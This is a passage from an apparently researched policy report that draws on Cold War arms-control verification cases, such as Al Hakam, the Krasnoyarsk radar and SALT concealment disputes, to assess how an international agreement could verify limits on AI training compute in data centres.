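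Other features did not fit the plant's stated purpose of making feed. It was remote and heavily guarded, and its widely spaced buildings were better suited to surviving an air attack than to making feed cheaply. After the war it did produce some feed and a bacterial insecticide, which made the cover story partly true and gave Iraq a product to show inspectors. But inspectors found that the plant dried the insecticide into particles small enough to lodge in the lungs, much finer than a crop spray needs.

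Inspectors had suspected Al Hakam for years but could not prove what it was. The unexplained tonnes of growth medium discredited the cover story much more than the plant's appearance did. Iraq later declared that its whole program had made about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax, much of it at Al Hakam. UNSCOM supervised the plant's demolition in 1996.

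### Why nuclear inspections were possible

Nuclear plants are dual-use too, yet most governments let inspectors into them. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute the difference to two properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the two uses develop along separate paths, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly a civilian item can become a weapon. If the uses look alike, other states need intrusive checks to detect cheating.

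Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends partly on how cheap each additional unit is. When integration is high, an inspector checking one activity can learn secrets about many others, so governments resist inspections.

When a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, and it is highly integrated into both the military and the civilian economy, an agreement needs inspections that governments are unwilling to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They placed five of the 24 military technologies they examined in it, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Of the five, only biotechnology was covered by an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

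| | Telling civil from military use | Integration | Main obstacle to an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Hard until late in a weapons program | Low: power, research and a few military roles | Detecting cheating, which inspections can address |
| Biotechnology since the 1950s | Hard: same microbes and equipment | High: medicine, farming and industry | Detecting cheating without exposing secrets |
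| AI | Hard: same chips and similar software | High and rising in both civilian and military work | Detecting cheating without exposing secrets |

Inspectors often have to enter an enrichment plant to learn what it is making, but they learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. A similar visit to a biotechnology facility might expose a drug company's trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to be worse for AI, because inspecting one system could reveal algorithms that a government also uses in its weapons or intelligence work.

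A technology can move into or out of the dead zone. Satellites became harder to police in the 1970s, as civilian and military spacecraft grew more alike and more widely used. Long-range rockets became easier to police. In 1964 American negotiators wanted inspections to tell Soviet missiles from space launchers, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both sides were putting missiles in underground silos, while space launchers still stood on large open pads, so the SALT agreements did not need inspectors.

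Vaynman and Volpe have less evidence for where they place AI in their framework than for the rest of it. Their data cover weapons and the platforms that carry them but leave out components such as microprocessors, and they discuss AI only in their conclusion. They also ask whether military uses can be told from civilian ones, but an agreement could apply the same cap on training to both. Inspectors would then need to know how large a training run was, but not whether it was military.

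The chemical industry is another reason for caution about the dead zone. It is at least as widespread as biotechnology, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections, with limits that protect trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that these inspections were easier to accept because chemical weapons had only a narrow military role. AI's military role is not narrow, but large training clusters are much less widespread than AI itself, and governments could make inspections easier to accept by keeping military work out of the buildings that hold them.

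### Prohibited training in a declared data centre

A declared data centre would be excellent cover for prohibited work because it has a legitimate reason to own thousands of accelerators, use a great deal of power and employ people who know how to train models. An operator can switch accelerators from serving customers to training a model by loading different software, whereas Biopreparat's factories would have needed time to switch to weapons production.

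The simpler deception would be to declare that a centre only answers users' requests and then use all of it for training. This would be risky, because the centre would have few real users and its internal traffic would not match its declared use. A careful operator would mix real civilian work with prohibited work, as Biopreparat did.

Suppose a centre has 100,000 H100s, and its software achieves 50 per cent of their theoretical speed. The operator tells inspectors that it achieves 40 per cent. The declared work then needs only

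$$\frac{0.40}{0.50} = 80\%$$

of the available chip time, which leaves the equivalent of 20,000 chips for something else. Those chips would perform $10^{24}$ operations, the prohibited level in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, in about 28 hours. They would reach $10^{26}$ in nearly four months. An electricity meter might show nothing odd, because the operator has claimed that all the chips are busy.

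Chip time poses the same problem as growth medium. To find a surplus, inspectors need an independent estimate of how much the civilian work should use. Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the unsolved research problems. A verifier would have to predict the best efficiency a given workload could reach on a given cluster, but operators have strong reasons to keep their best software improvements secret.

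### Checking what the chips did

Most current proposals try to check the work itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one such system in detail. It is meant for rivals who don't trust each other's chips, and it would fit onto existing hardware. It works in four steps:

1. Network taps record the data passing between the servers.
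2. The taps give the verifier a hash of each record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The operator keeps the data itself.
3. The verifier later picks some records at random, and the operator has to produce them inside a sealed computing facility.
4. Computers there repeat the calculation and report whether the result matches. They release only the answer that both sides have agreed to disclose.

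Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction $f$ of the records is false and the verifier tests $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If one record in a hundred is false, 300 tests give a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. If one in ten thousand is false, the verifier needs about 30,000 tests for the same chance. An automated system can manage that number, and the one in the draft is expected to screen millions of workloads a day. These figures assume that a test always recognises a false record and that the taps miss nothing.

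A successful match would show that a recorded output came from the declared model, program and input, which is much more than the visitors to Obolensk could establish. But it would not show that the program was permitted. For inference, governments could agree on a list of approved models and software and treat everything else as a violation. Training is harder to check because the model changes at every step and the operator wants to keep the method secret. Baker and colleagues discuss repeating selected parts of a training run, but warn that an operator might design code or data to pass this test.

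Another approach is to make a data centre bad at training. The accelerators in a large run have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, while inference needs far less traffic between racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would therefore remove the fast network between racks. Suppose inspectors also limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, which by rough estimates would still allow ordinary inference. A full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take

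$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{7}} = 10^{5} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 28 hours. Ordinary training needs an update every few seconds.

Developers are already learning to train with much less communication. Covenant-72B's developers trained a model with 72 billion weights by compressing its updates 146-fold and exchanging them only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a model with a trillion weights, each rack would compute for about five minutes and then spend about 45 minutes sending its update, making training roughly ten times slower. A centre with 100,000 chips would still have the training power of 10,000, enough to pass Scher and colleagues' limit in a little over two days. This estimate is very rough, because Covenant-72B used only about 20 copies of the model and a frontier run might need thousands.

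Inspectors could also regularly wipe each rack's memory, so that a hidden run would lose its progress. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, a wipe took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

### How ready these methods are

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated rules on data-centre computing as not verifiable at that time but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They assumed that algorithms may improve quickly, that training can be spread across many sites and that the agreement would have to cover secret military work. Their scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres and a separate centre that both sides had checked, where computers could examine sensitive data without revealing it.

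Vaynman and Volpe think the conflict between detection and secrecy will doom controls on military AI. Their argument is strong if a foreign inspector has to look at the code, but weaker if a sealed computer, as Harack and colleagues propose, can answer one agreed question and release nothing else. Their design is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that rival governments would trust such a computer, and the long record of failed negotiations counts against it.

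The field is active but young. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to compare methods, including recomputation, sensors and confidential computing, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's system is still at version 0.2 and, according to the draft, needs criticism on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. A reply in the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests starting with checks on inference, and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. Until then, auditors would have to rely on the operator to show them every model it had trained.

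False alarms may be as troublesome as missed violations. A stray bit flip or a software error can make an honest record fail its test. The draft's case for deterrence is that a state will not cheat if

$$p \times C > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $C$ the cost of getting caught and $G$ the gain from cheating. If the state can plausibly blame a malfunction, $C$ falls. If the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The draft calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, that moves from an anomaly to fuller disclosure and ends in a finding of error or malice. The trilateral visits had no such procedure, and designing one may be harder than building the taps.

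Secrecy is the other main objection. To repeat a calculation, a verifier's computer must receive the model, the software and perhaps a customer's private messages. The draft proposes physically isolating this computer, but an algorithmic secret can be short enough to leak through a very narrow channel. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could remove the need to trust the computer, but they are still very slow to produce. In one small experiment, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. Proving only a tiny random sample of calculations might make the proofs practical, although specialists disagree about how much work each one would require.

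Governments have rejected biological inspections on similar grounds. In 2001 the United States opposed a draft protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), it mainly objected that the checks would not work well, that cheats could use them to claim compliance, and that they would expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and biodefence laboratories. The concern about false reassurance also applies to AI, because passing a weak test would give a data centre's operator a better cover story.

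Workload checks may also miss a violation in which every recorded calculation is permitted. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, or on the models' own attempts to solve problems. Producing that material is inference and can use much of the computing in a training run. A state could generate it openly at a declared centre, claiming a plausible commercial purpose, and use a much smaller hidden cluster to adjust the weights. Recomputing the declared work would find no discrepancy. To catch this, an agreement would need rules on what operators may do with the output, and inspectors would still have to find the hidden cluster.

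## The Krasnoyarsk radar and its space-tracking explanation

When equipment has both permitted and prohibited uses, outsiders may need years to prove what its owner intends. Treaty drafters can partly avoid this problem by limiting a proxy, a feature that outsiders can see or count and that usually accompanies the prohibited use. The ABM Treaty did this by limiting where early-warning radars could stand and which way they could face. In the 1980s the Soviet Union broke that rule with the huge Krasnoyarsk radar in the middle of Siberia, which it said was for tracking objects in space.

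### The rule for early-warning radars

The treaty banned nationwide missile defences and anything that would provide "a base" for one. A missile defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them. The radars take years to build, so a country that already had them could add the rest of the system comparatively quickly. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a report to Congress, Reagan (1987) called such radars the "long lead-time elements" of a territorial defence.

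Both countries also wanted radars to warn them of an attack, but a large warning radar can do some of the work of a missile-defence radar. Both jobs suit a phased array, an antenna that steers its beam electronically and can track many objects at once. The negotiators therefore separated the two uses by location. Under Article VI of the ABM Treaty, each side could build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the coast facing the sea can detect incoming warheads, but it loses track of them once they pass overhead towards targets inland. A radar deep inside the country that faces across its own territory can keep tracking them, which makes it more useful for defending the area it covers.

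A second rule used size. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a document that accompanied the treaty, defines a radar's "potential" as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. The two sides agreed not to deploy phased arrays with a potential above three million, apart from listed exceptions. An antenna of 1,200 square metres, the size of the transmitters on the largest Soviet warning radars, reaches that limit with a mean power of only

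$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{1{,}200} = 2{,}500 \text{ watts},$$

about as much as an electric kettle uses. Nobody could have argued that one of these radars was too small to count.

The exceptions covered the permitted missile-defence and early-warning radars, and any radar used for "tracking objects in outer space" or as national technical means. A space-tracking radar could be built anywhere and face any direction. Whether a large radar in the Soviet interior was legal therefore depended on its purpose.

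### What the satellites showed

In July 1983, American analysts identified the radar near the village of Abalakovo, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk. By early August the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, was publicly citing satellite photographs of it as evidence of Soviet cheating. The receiver building was 95 metres long and would be 86 metres high when finished, yet the analysts judged that construction had been under way for two to two and a half years before they noticed it.

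*Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR*, a 1984 report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, gives most of the technical case against the Soviet explanation that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for space tracking. The radar stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced northeast across eastern Siberia and closed a gap in Soviet warning coverage. It closely resembled four other radars that the center's analysts had identified as early-warning stations.

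The antennas leaned back 20 degrees, like those of the other early-warning radars, which was further evidence that the radar was meant for early warning. An older Soviet early-warning radar with the same tilt could follow objects from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it, which suits warheads arriving from far away. Satellites can pass at any angle above the horizon, and the older Soviet radars that the analysts thought were mainly for tracking satellites combined antennas tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees.

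Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, says that the radar would certainly have tracked satellites, because since 1972 Soviet planners had wanted their early-warning radars to do that too. But he thinks it should still have counted as an early-warning radar, since it was the same type as the ones at Pechora and Gabala. Reagan (1984) told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and by the end of 1985 his administration was calling it a violation without that qualifier.

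### Why Moscow chose the site

The best evidence suggests that the Soviet Union built the radar at Krasnoyarsk to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A legal radar covering the northeast would have had to stand somewhere like Norilsk, in the Arctic, where the weather was brutal and there was no infrastructure to support construction. Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff preferred the cheaper inland site. Space tracking could serve as the public rationale because that explanation was "not entirely false".

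Former insiders have reasons to prefer an innocent-sounding motive, but the CIA reached nearly the same conclusion during the dispute. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), an internal CIA report of June 1986 found that the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning, and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The agency declassified the report only in 2000.

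The gap was not very dangerous. Podvig says the only American missiles that could have exploited it were on submarines in the Pacific, and these were not accurate or powerful enough for a disarming first strike. The Soviet Union broke a major treaty to save money on a radar it could have done without. But Russia still wanted a radar in the area, and in 2017, long after the United States had left the treaty, it brought a newer early-warning station into service at nearby Yeniseysk.

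### The visit, the counter-charges and the admission

Some Soviet officials privately accepted the American argument. Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on defence, wrote in a December 1986 note that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced into the country. The Soviet government kept to its space-tracking explanation in public.

In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, won permission to show the site to three members of the US Congress, Bob Carr, Thomas Downey and Jim Moody. They spent almost four hours there with staff, including a physicist and an engineer. Hoffman reports that the group took more than 1,000 photographs without interference. The visit was a remarkable change in Soviet secrecy, but it could add little about the radar's location or direction, which satellites had already established. A month later Gorbachev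 offered to stop construction for a year. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, said the United States would accept nothing less than dismantlement.

The Soviet Union complained in turn about two large American phased-array radars, one already installed at Thule, in Greenland, and another under construction at Fylingdales, in England. A Soviet leadership memo of November 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), argues that Article VI forbade such radars outside a country's own territory. The United States replied that it was modernising warning radars that already stood at both places. The memo proposes that all three radars, including Krasnoyarsk, be mothballed and that both sides drop their claims.

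The Soviet complaint had some merit. Article VI restricted only radars deployed "in the future", which protected the old American stations. But the treaty's clause on modernisation and replacement refers to missile-defence systems and their components, not to early-warning radars. The American case therefore depended on treating a new kind of radar at an old site as the same deployment. That argument is debatable, though easier to defend than one for a new radar at a new site in the interior.

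The Soviet Union kept trying to save the Siberian radar. It transferred the station to its Academy of Sciences, and in 1988 a Soviet negotiator informally suggested running it jointly with the United States for deep-space tracking, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The United States refused and said that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood.

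In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the station was an early-warning radar and that the Soviet Union would dismantle it. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation of ABM", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He also claimed that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memo. The Soviet Union dismantled the radar before finishing it.

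### What location and direction could prove

The satellite images showed where the radar stood and which way it faced. This gave the United States a much stronger case than Western visitors had at Biopreparat's institutes, where the hosts could offer a civilian use for each suspicious object. It also allowed people who disagreed about Soviet intentions to agree that the Soviet Union had breached the treaty. Krepon names Paul Warnke and Robert McNamara among the prominent supporters of arms control who rejected the Soviet explanation. Even Katayev's private concession was based on the direction of the antenna.

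The radar's purpose remained in dispute because the treaty's rule depended on it. Article VI applied only to radars "for early warning", and the exception for space tracking also depended on use. A ban on all phased arrays above the size limit anywhere in the interior would have made the Soviet explanation irrelevant. It would also have kept both countries from putting space-tracking radars where they wanted them, which is presumably why they didn't agree to one.

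An article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) also argued that the radar did not technically violate the treaty until it worked as an early-warning station. The treaty's wording allowed this reading, because it defines missile-defence components to include those under construction but has no similar provision for early-warning radars.

The proxy also could not show whether Moscow was preparing a nationwide defence. The Defense Department stressed that possibility, while the CIA thought the radar "potentially quite vulnerable" to attack, as The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported. The Soviet Union had also begun three similar radars on its periphery. Reagan's 1987 report accepted that their location and direction were legal, but raised the concern that they would increase the number of such radars by half. The rule thus prohibited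 one radar whose site Moscow had probably chosen to save money, and allowed three others that also alarmed Washington. Such mismatches are normal when a rule relies on a proxy, and they seem acceptable when the alternative is a rule that nobody can check.

### Observable limits for data centres

The wording of a compute agreement could easily reproduce the space-tracking exception. If it limited "data centres used to train frontier models", an owner could say that a building was for weather forecasting or film animation, which might be partly true. A limit on any group of accelerators above a stated size would apply whatever the owner's purpose. Scher and colleagues' draft takes this approach. It allows no more than 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents in one place, so a hospital with 20 unmonitored H100s would be in breach even if it used them only to study cancer.

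Hospitals, universities and armed forces would all ask for exemptions. Exemptions based on purpose would bring back the problem of verifying purpose, so it would be safer to base them on something inspectors can check. For example, a hospital could keep its chips if it registered them and let inspectors count them.

Registration would work well as a proxy if the duty to register applied to hardware, because an unregistered hall with 5,000 accelerators would break the rule whatever they were computing. The owner could still blame an oversight, though that excuse is much less believable for a large site than for a single small one. Registration also doesn't address operators who register a site but lie about the work done there.

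**Size** could be measured by the number of accelerators or by electrical capacity. A site that exceeded a limit on accelerators would have no innocent explanation, but inspectors would have to go inside to count them. Electrical capacity is easier to judge from outside. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a limit of 100 megawatts would allow roughly 70,000 chips. But factories and ordinary cloud services also use that much power, and governments would never accept a limit that covered all of them. If the limit covered only sites with accelerators, the owner of a large building could claim to have none, and outsiders would again be arguing about what was inside.

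A rule on location would have a weaker basis for AI clusters than for radars, because a radar's position determines what it can detect, while a cluster can train the same model in Norilsk or Krasnoyarsk. Such a rule could still help if the agreement named the only places where large clusters were allowed. Any large cluster elsewhere would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Finding a big new data centre outside those places would at least justify an inspection, though it might hold no accelerators.

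**Network links** are closer to the direction of an antenna, because they affect what the equipment can do. Under a cap on link speeds between racks at inference centres, a faster link would be a breach even if the operator wanted it for backups. Satellites can't measure link speeds, so this rule too would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside the centres. Training methods that need little communication, like Covenant-72B's, would also weaken the cap.

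The dispute over Thule and Fylingdales suggests a further problem for all four rules. An agreement will probably include allowances for existing data centres, and their owners will replace old chips with faster ones. If an allowance covers a building without limiting its computing capacity, a state could multiply that capacity and call it modernisation. Stating the allowance in H100-equivalents would prevent this, provided the parties agreed on how to convert each new chip.

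Drafters should also consider what it costs to comply. The Soviet Union had a legal site for its radar and rejected it as too expensive. If a compute agreement allowed large clusters only where electricity was scarce or construction slow, some governments would be tempted to build elsewhere and think of an explanation later.

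## Soviet camouflage against satellite reconnaissance

The Krasnoyarsk radar stood in full view of American satellites, so the two governments argued about its purpose, not its existence. The Soviet Union tried harder to control what outsiders could see of its nuclear plants, missiles and submarines. Intelligence agencies call this denial and deception. Denial means hiding something, for example by putting a net over a missile launcher, and deception means presenting something fake, such as a dummy missile or the business in a cover story.

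A government that refuses to publish a missile's design or a factory's output is practicing ordinary secrecy, which doesn't change what a satellite would see. The SALT agreements banned some forms of denial but not ordinary secrecy, and much of the argument in the 1970s and 1980s was about where one ended and the other began.

### Ten cities missing from the map

*The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Bukharin's study in the CIA's journal, describes how the Soviet Union hid its nuclear weapons program. No agreement limited Soviet production of bomb material in those years, so the concealment was not treaty evasion, but it is good evidence of what a determined state could hide from aircraft and satellites.

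The most sensitive plants and laboratories were in ten closed cities that appeared on no map. Unclassified papers called them by the name of a nearby town and a number, such as Arzamas-16. That city, now Sarov, was a warhead design centre covering 232 square kilometres behind double fences, and outsiders could not even pick mushrooms in the zone around it. New residents promised not to mention nearby rivers or lakes, which might help someone find the city. Prisoners did much of the construction. The security service chose men with years left to serve and sent them to remote camps afterwards.

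The Soviets chose the site of their first plutonium complex to help conceal it. The original plan put it near the Ufa River, where it would have needed cooling towers. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, warned that the towers would give off large amounts of steam, especially in winter. He proposed a site beside Lake Kyzyltash, whose water could cool the plant without towers. He answered the objection that pilots could use the lake as a landmark by saying that the district was full of lakes of much the same shape. The government built the complex, now called Mayak, by the lake.

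By 1965 American intelligence had nevertheless identified every Soviet centre that made plutonium or highly enriched uranium, along with the main warhead plants. These sites were too big to hide from satellites. The CIA may have missed the institutes and factories in Moscow, Novosibirsk and other cities that worked on the non-nuclear parts of warheads, because these had no distinctive features.

Learning what went on inside the buildings was much harder. Analysts could estimate the electricity going into the enrichment plants reasonably well from images and studies of the power grid, but they could not tell how much enriched uranium came out, because that depended on the efficiency of the equipment. The Soviet Union opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and was running a full industrial plant by 1964, yet that year analysts judged that it was unlikely to be enriching much uranium with centrifuges.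 To protect this secret, Soviet managers said nothing when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the project, went home and patented a centrifuge design they considered theirs.

Outsiders watching a data centre would have the same difficulty, because newer chips can multiply a hall's computing output without changing its power use.

### What SALT prohibited

Article XV of SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), protected national technical means from interference and banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The 1972 interim agreement, which the National Academies reproduce, had the same clause on concealment.

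Both agreements exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had always assembled submarines in a covered hall could continue to do so. A new roof over an open dock might be a breach, but only if its owner had built it to hide something and it impeded verification, and the accuser had to argue both points.

The Soviet Union complained that the shelters American crews put over Minuteman silos during construction and modernisation hid the work. The United States complained in 1977 about a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range, and the Soviet side removed it. SALT II then specifically banned silo shelters that impede verification. It also barred each side from hiding which launcher a missile had used in a test. If a launcher type had fired a missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted towards a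 lower cap, so hiding the launcher used could keep a whole class of launchers out of that count.

Some provisions of SALT II went further and required the parties to make weapons easier to tell apart. For example, the Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft of the same type as one of its heavy bombers, and it agreed to give them visible differences showing that they could not serve as heavy bombers.

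In *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged that the United States could monitor most numerical limits with high or fairly high confidence, but that limits on a missile's characteristics were much more difficult to monitor. The committee also noted that the treaty allowed measures short of deliberate concealment and did not specify which collection systems counted as national technical means. Without a treaty, though, the Soviet Union would have been free to hide whatever it could.

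### Complaints behind closed doors

Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body created under the ABM Treaty. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They met in private and could publish their proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that this privacy made the discussions fairly candid, but conceded that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. The commission had held 15 sessions by the time he testified.

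The Standing Consultative Commission had some success in limiting Soviet concealment. A briefing paper for the White House's *Meeting of the National Security Council* (1975) records that the United States had recently raised four compliance issues at a special session. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later credited vigorous American pressure in the commission with halting an expansion of Soviet concealment, but it expected nearly all the existing concealment and deception to continue. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press article, describes a report in which Secretary of State Cyrus Vance said that Moscow had exploited loopholes but committed no clear-cut violation of SALT I. Vance needed the Senate's support for SALT II, which gave him a reason to be lenient.

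The commission mattered much less in Reagan's first term. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder. A complaints body can also only take up concealment that somebody has noticed. Everard quotes the reconnaissance specialist Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden".

### Encrypted telemetry and the SS-16

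During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance to the ground. These signals, called telemetry, also help a foreign listening station work out the missile's weight and payload. That mattered because SALT II allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed from an existing type's by more than 5 per cent, a margin that is hard to check from photographs. But the treaty banned encrypting telemetry only "whenever such denial impedes verification".

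Reagan's January 1984 report to Congress called Soviet encryption of missile-test signals a violation. The encryption was easy to establish, because the United States could receive the signals but not read them. Whether it impeded verification was a matter of judgement, and to prove that it did, the United States would have had to say which signals it needed, revealing what its listening stations could do. The report gives one good example, the SS-25 missile, for which the administration had usable data from only one test. In that test, the part carrying the warhead weighed less than half of the total payload. SALT II prohibited this for existing single-warhead types because the spare capacity could make it easy to add more warheads.

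The evidence on the SS-16 was weaker. The Soviet Union had promised not to produce, test or deploy this long-range missile, or to make its third stage. It made the other two stages for the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. In June 1979 it declared that all 1,398 of its launchers for intercontinental missiles were fixed. American analysts suspected that it was keeping mobile SS-16s ready for use at Plesetsk, in the north. But Plesetsk was one of the two Soviet test ranges named in the treaty, so missile equipment there was not suspicious in itself. Reagan's report called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and the deployment a "probable violation".

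The administration updated its findings a year later, as summarised by Reagan, in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1985):

| Issue | January 1984 | February 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted telemetry | Violation | Violation |
| SS-25 as a second new type of missile | Probable violation | Violation |
| SS-16 deployment | Probable violation | Probable violation |
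| Reuse of dismantled missile sites | Not covered | In compliance |
| Conversion of missile submarines | Not covered | In compliance |

These findings came from one side. Pike and Rich (1984), of the Federation of American Scientists, wrote that Senate conservatives had demanded the first report partly to use as evidence for shelving arms control. The administration's two findings of compliance count somewhat in its favour. *NSDD 161*, a presidential directive, judged that turning an old missile submarine into a longer one with modern cruise missiles was a threat but not a violation.

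SALT II never entered into force, so it was also unclear what obligations the Soviet Union could violate. Reagan's 1984 report held that international law barred both countries from defeating the treaty's purpose until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify. After that, each side had only a political commitment. It seems fair to treat the encryption as established, its illegality as a strong but contested argument, and the SS-16 deployment as an allegation. The newspaper reporter Gertz (1986) described a later American report that the Soviet Union was probably removing SS-16s from Plesetsk, and took this as proof of deployment. If the observation was right, the missiles had been at Plesetsk, but they might have been in storage rather than deployed.

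### Writing a concealment ban for data centres

Bans on concealment have mostly been used between pairs of rivals. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral treaties. The finding covers only that database, and the analysis came out of a two-day research event. Still, the pattern makes sense because satellites and listening stations belong to individual states. A country without them would give up privacy under such a clause and gain no ability to monitor others.

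The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues applies the ABM Treaty's principle to an agreement meant for nearly every country. It supports states' own intelligence gathering, especially independent efforts by the United States and China to check compliance. The ABM wording would need few changes for this purpose. The United States and China would probably find the arrangement familiar, but other members would be accepting surveillance by both and might reasonably ask to see the results.

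The harder problem is defining "concealment" for AI compute. A country has to flight-test a missile before relying on it, and crews have to open its silo to load it. Some of this work happens outdoors, so a net over a silo is a conspicuous departure from normal practice. Computing always happens under a roof, so the roof couldn't count as a concealment measure. An exemption for current practices would also protect closed halls, encrypted traffic and the commercial data centres already operating in old mines.

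A ban on concealment could still apply to the equipment that data centres normally keep outside. The agreement could require owners to leave substations, generators and cooling units uncovered, and to announce a new building before the roof goes on so that satellites can photograph the inside. It should list these requirements rather than rely on a general rule against impeding verification, which would lead to the same kind of argument as the one over telemetry. The 1991 START treaty later banned most encryption of missile telemetry and required the two sides to exchange recordings. The equivalent for data centres would be a short list of measurements, such as hourly power use, that every operator must report in readable form whether or not anyone can prove a need for them.

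If a state had already decided to hide a cluster, such a ban would work much like a duty to report construction. It would give other governments a violation that is easier to prove. If they found a large power line running to a building with covered cooling units, they could object to the covers without first showing that the building held accelerators. The ban would do little about a site small enough to need no unusual equipment.

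### Data centres on the seabed

A state might also pick a site that hides the equipment without camouflage, as Kurchatov did with his lake. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines whether a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could run in sealed capsules on the seabed. Smaller versions exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs capsules commercially off Hainan. Neither project is known to have used AI accelerators.

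According to the study, power and cooling would be manageable. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, well within the capacity of undersea cables, and seawater is an excellent coolant. Repairs are the main obstacle. Unexpected faults interrupted Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have a fault about every half hour. Many common repairs involve unplugging a part or cleaning a fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A rich state could install many spares instead, but the costs and delays would be large, according to the study.

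Once running, the cluster would be hard to find. Its waste heat would warm the water flowing past by roughly

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{c\,v\,w\,d},$$

where $P$ is the heat released, $c$ the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, $v$ the speed of the current, $w$ the width of the cluster and $d$ the depth over which the water mixes. With 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres, a mixing depth of 10 metres and a current of 0.17 metres a second, the rise is about 0.3 °C. The sea surface varies by that much naturally, and most open coastal water moves faster. In a calm lake the rise could be between 0.7 and 2.4 °C, so Kurchatov's solution would be a poor one today.

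Listening is slightly more promising. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a sensor might pick them up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. At that range, the sensor would usually be inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so someone would probably still have to survey the seabed with sonar.

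Satellites have a much better chance of detecting such a site during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables the site needs. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. Maintenance would also bring ships back to the same spot repeatedly. But if a state finished laying its cables before an agreement began, there would be nothing suspicious to see at the construction stage.

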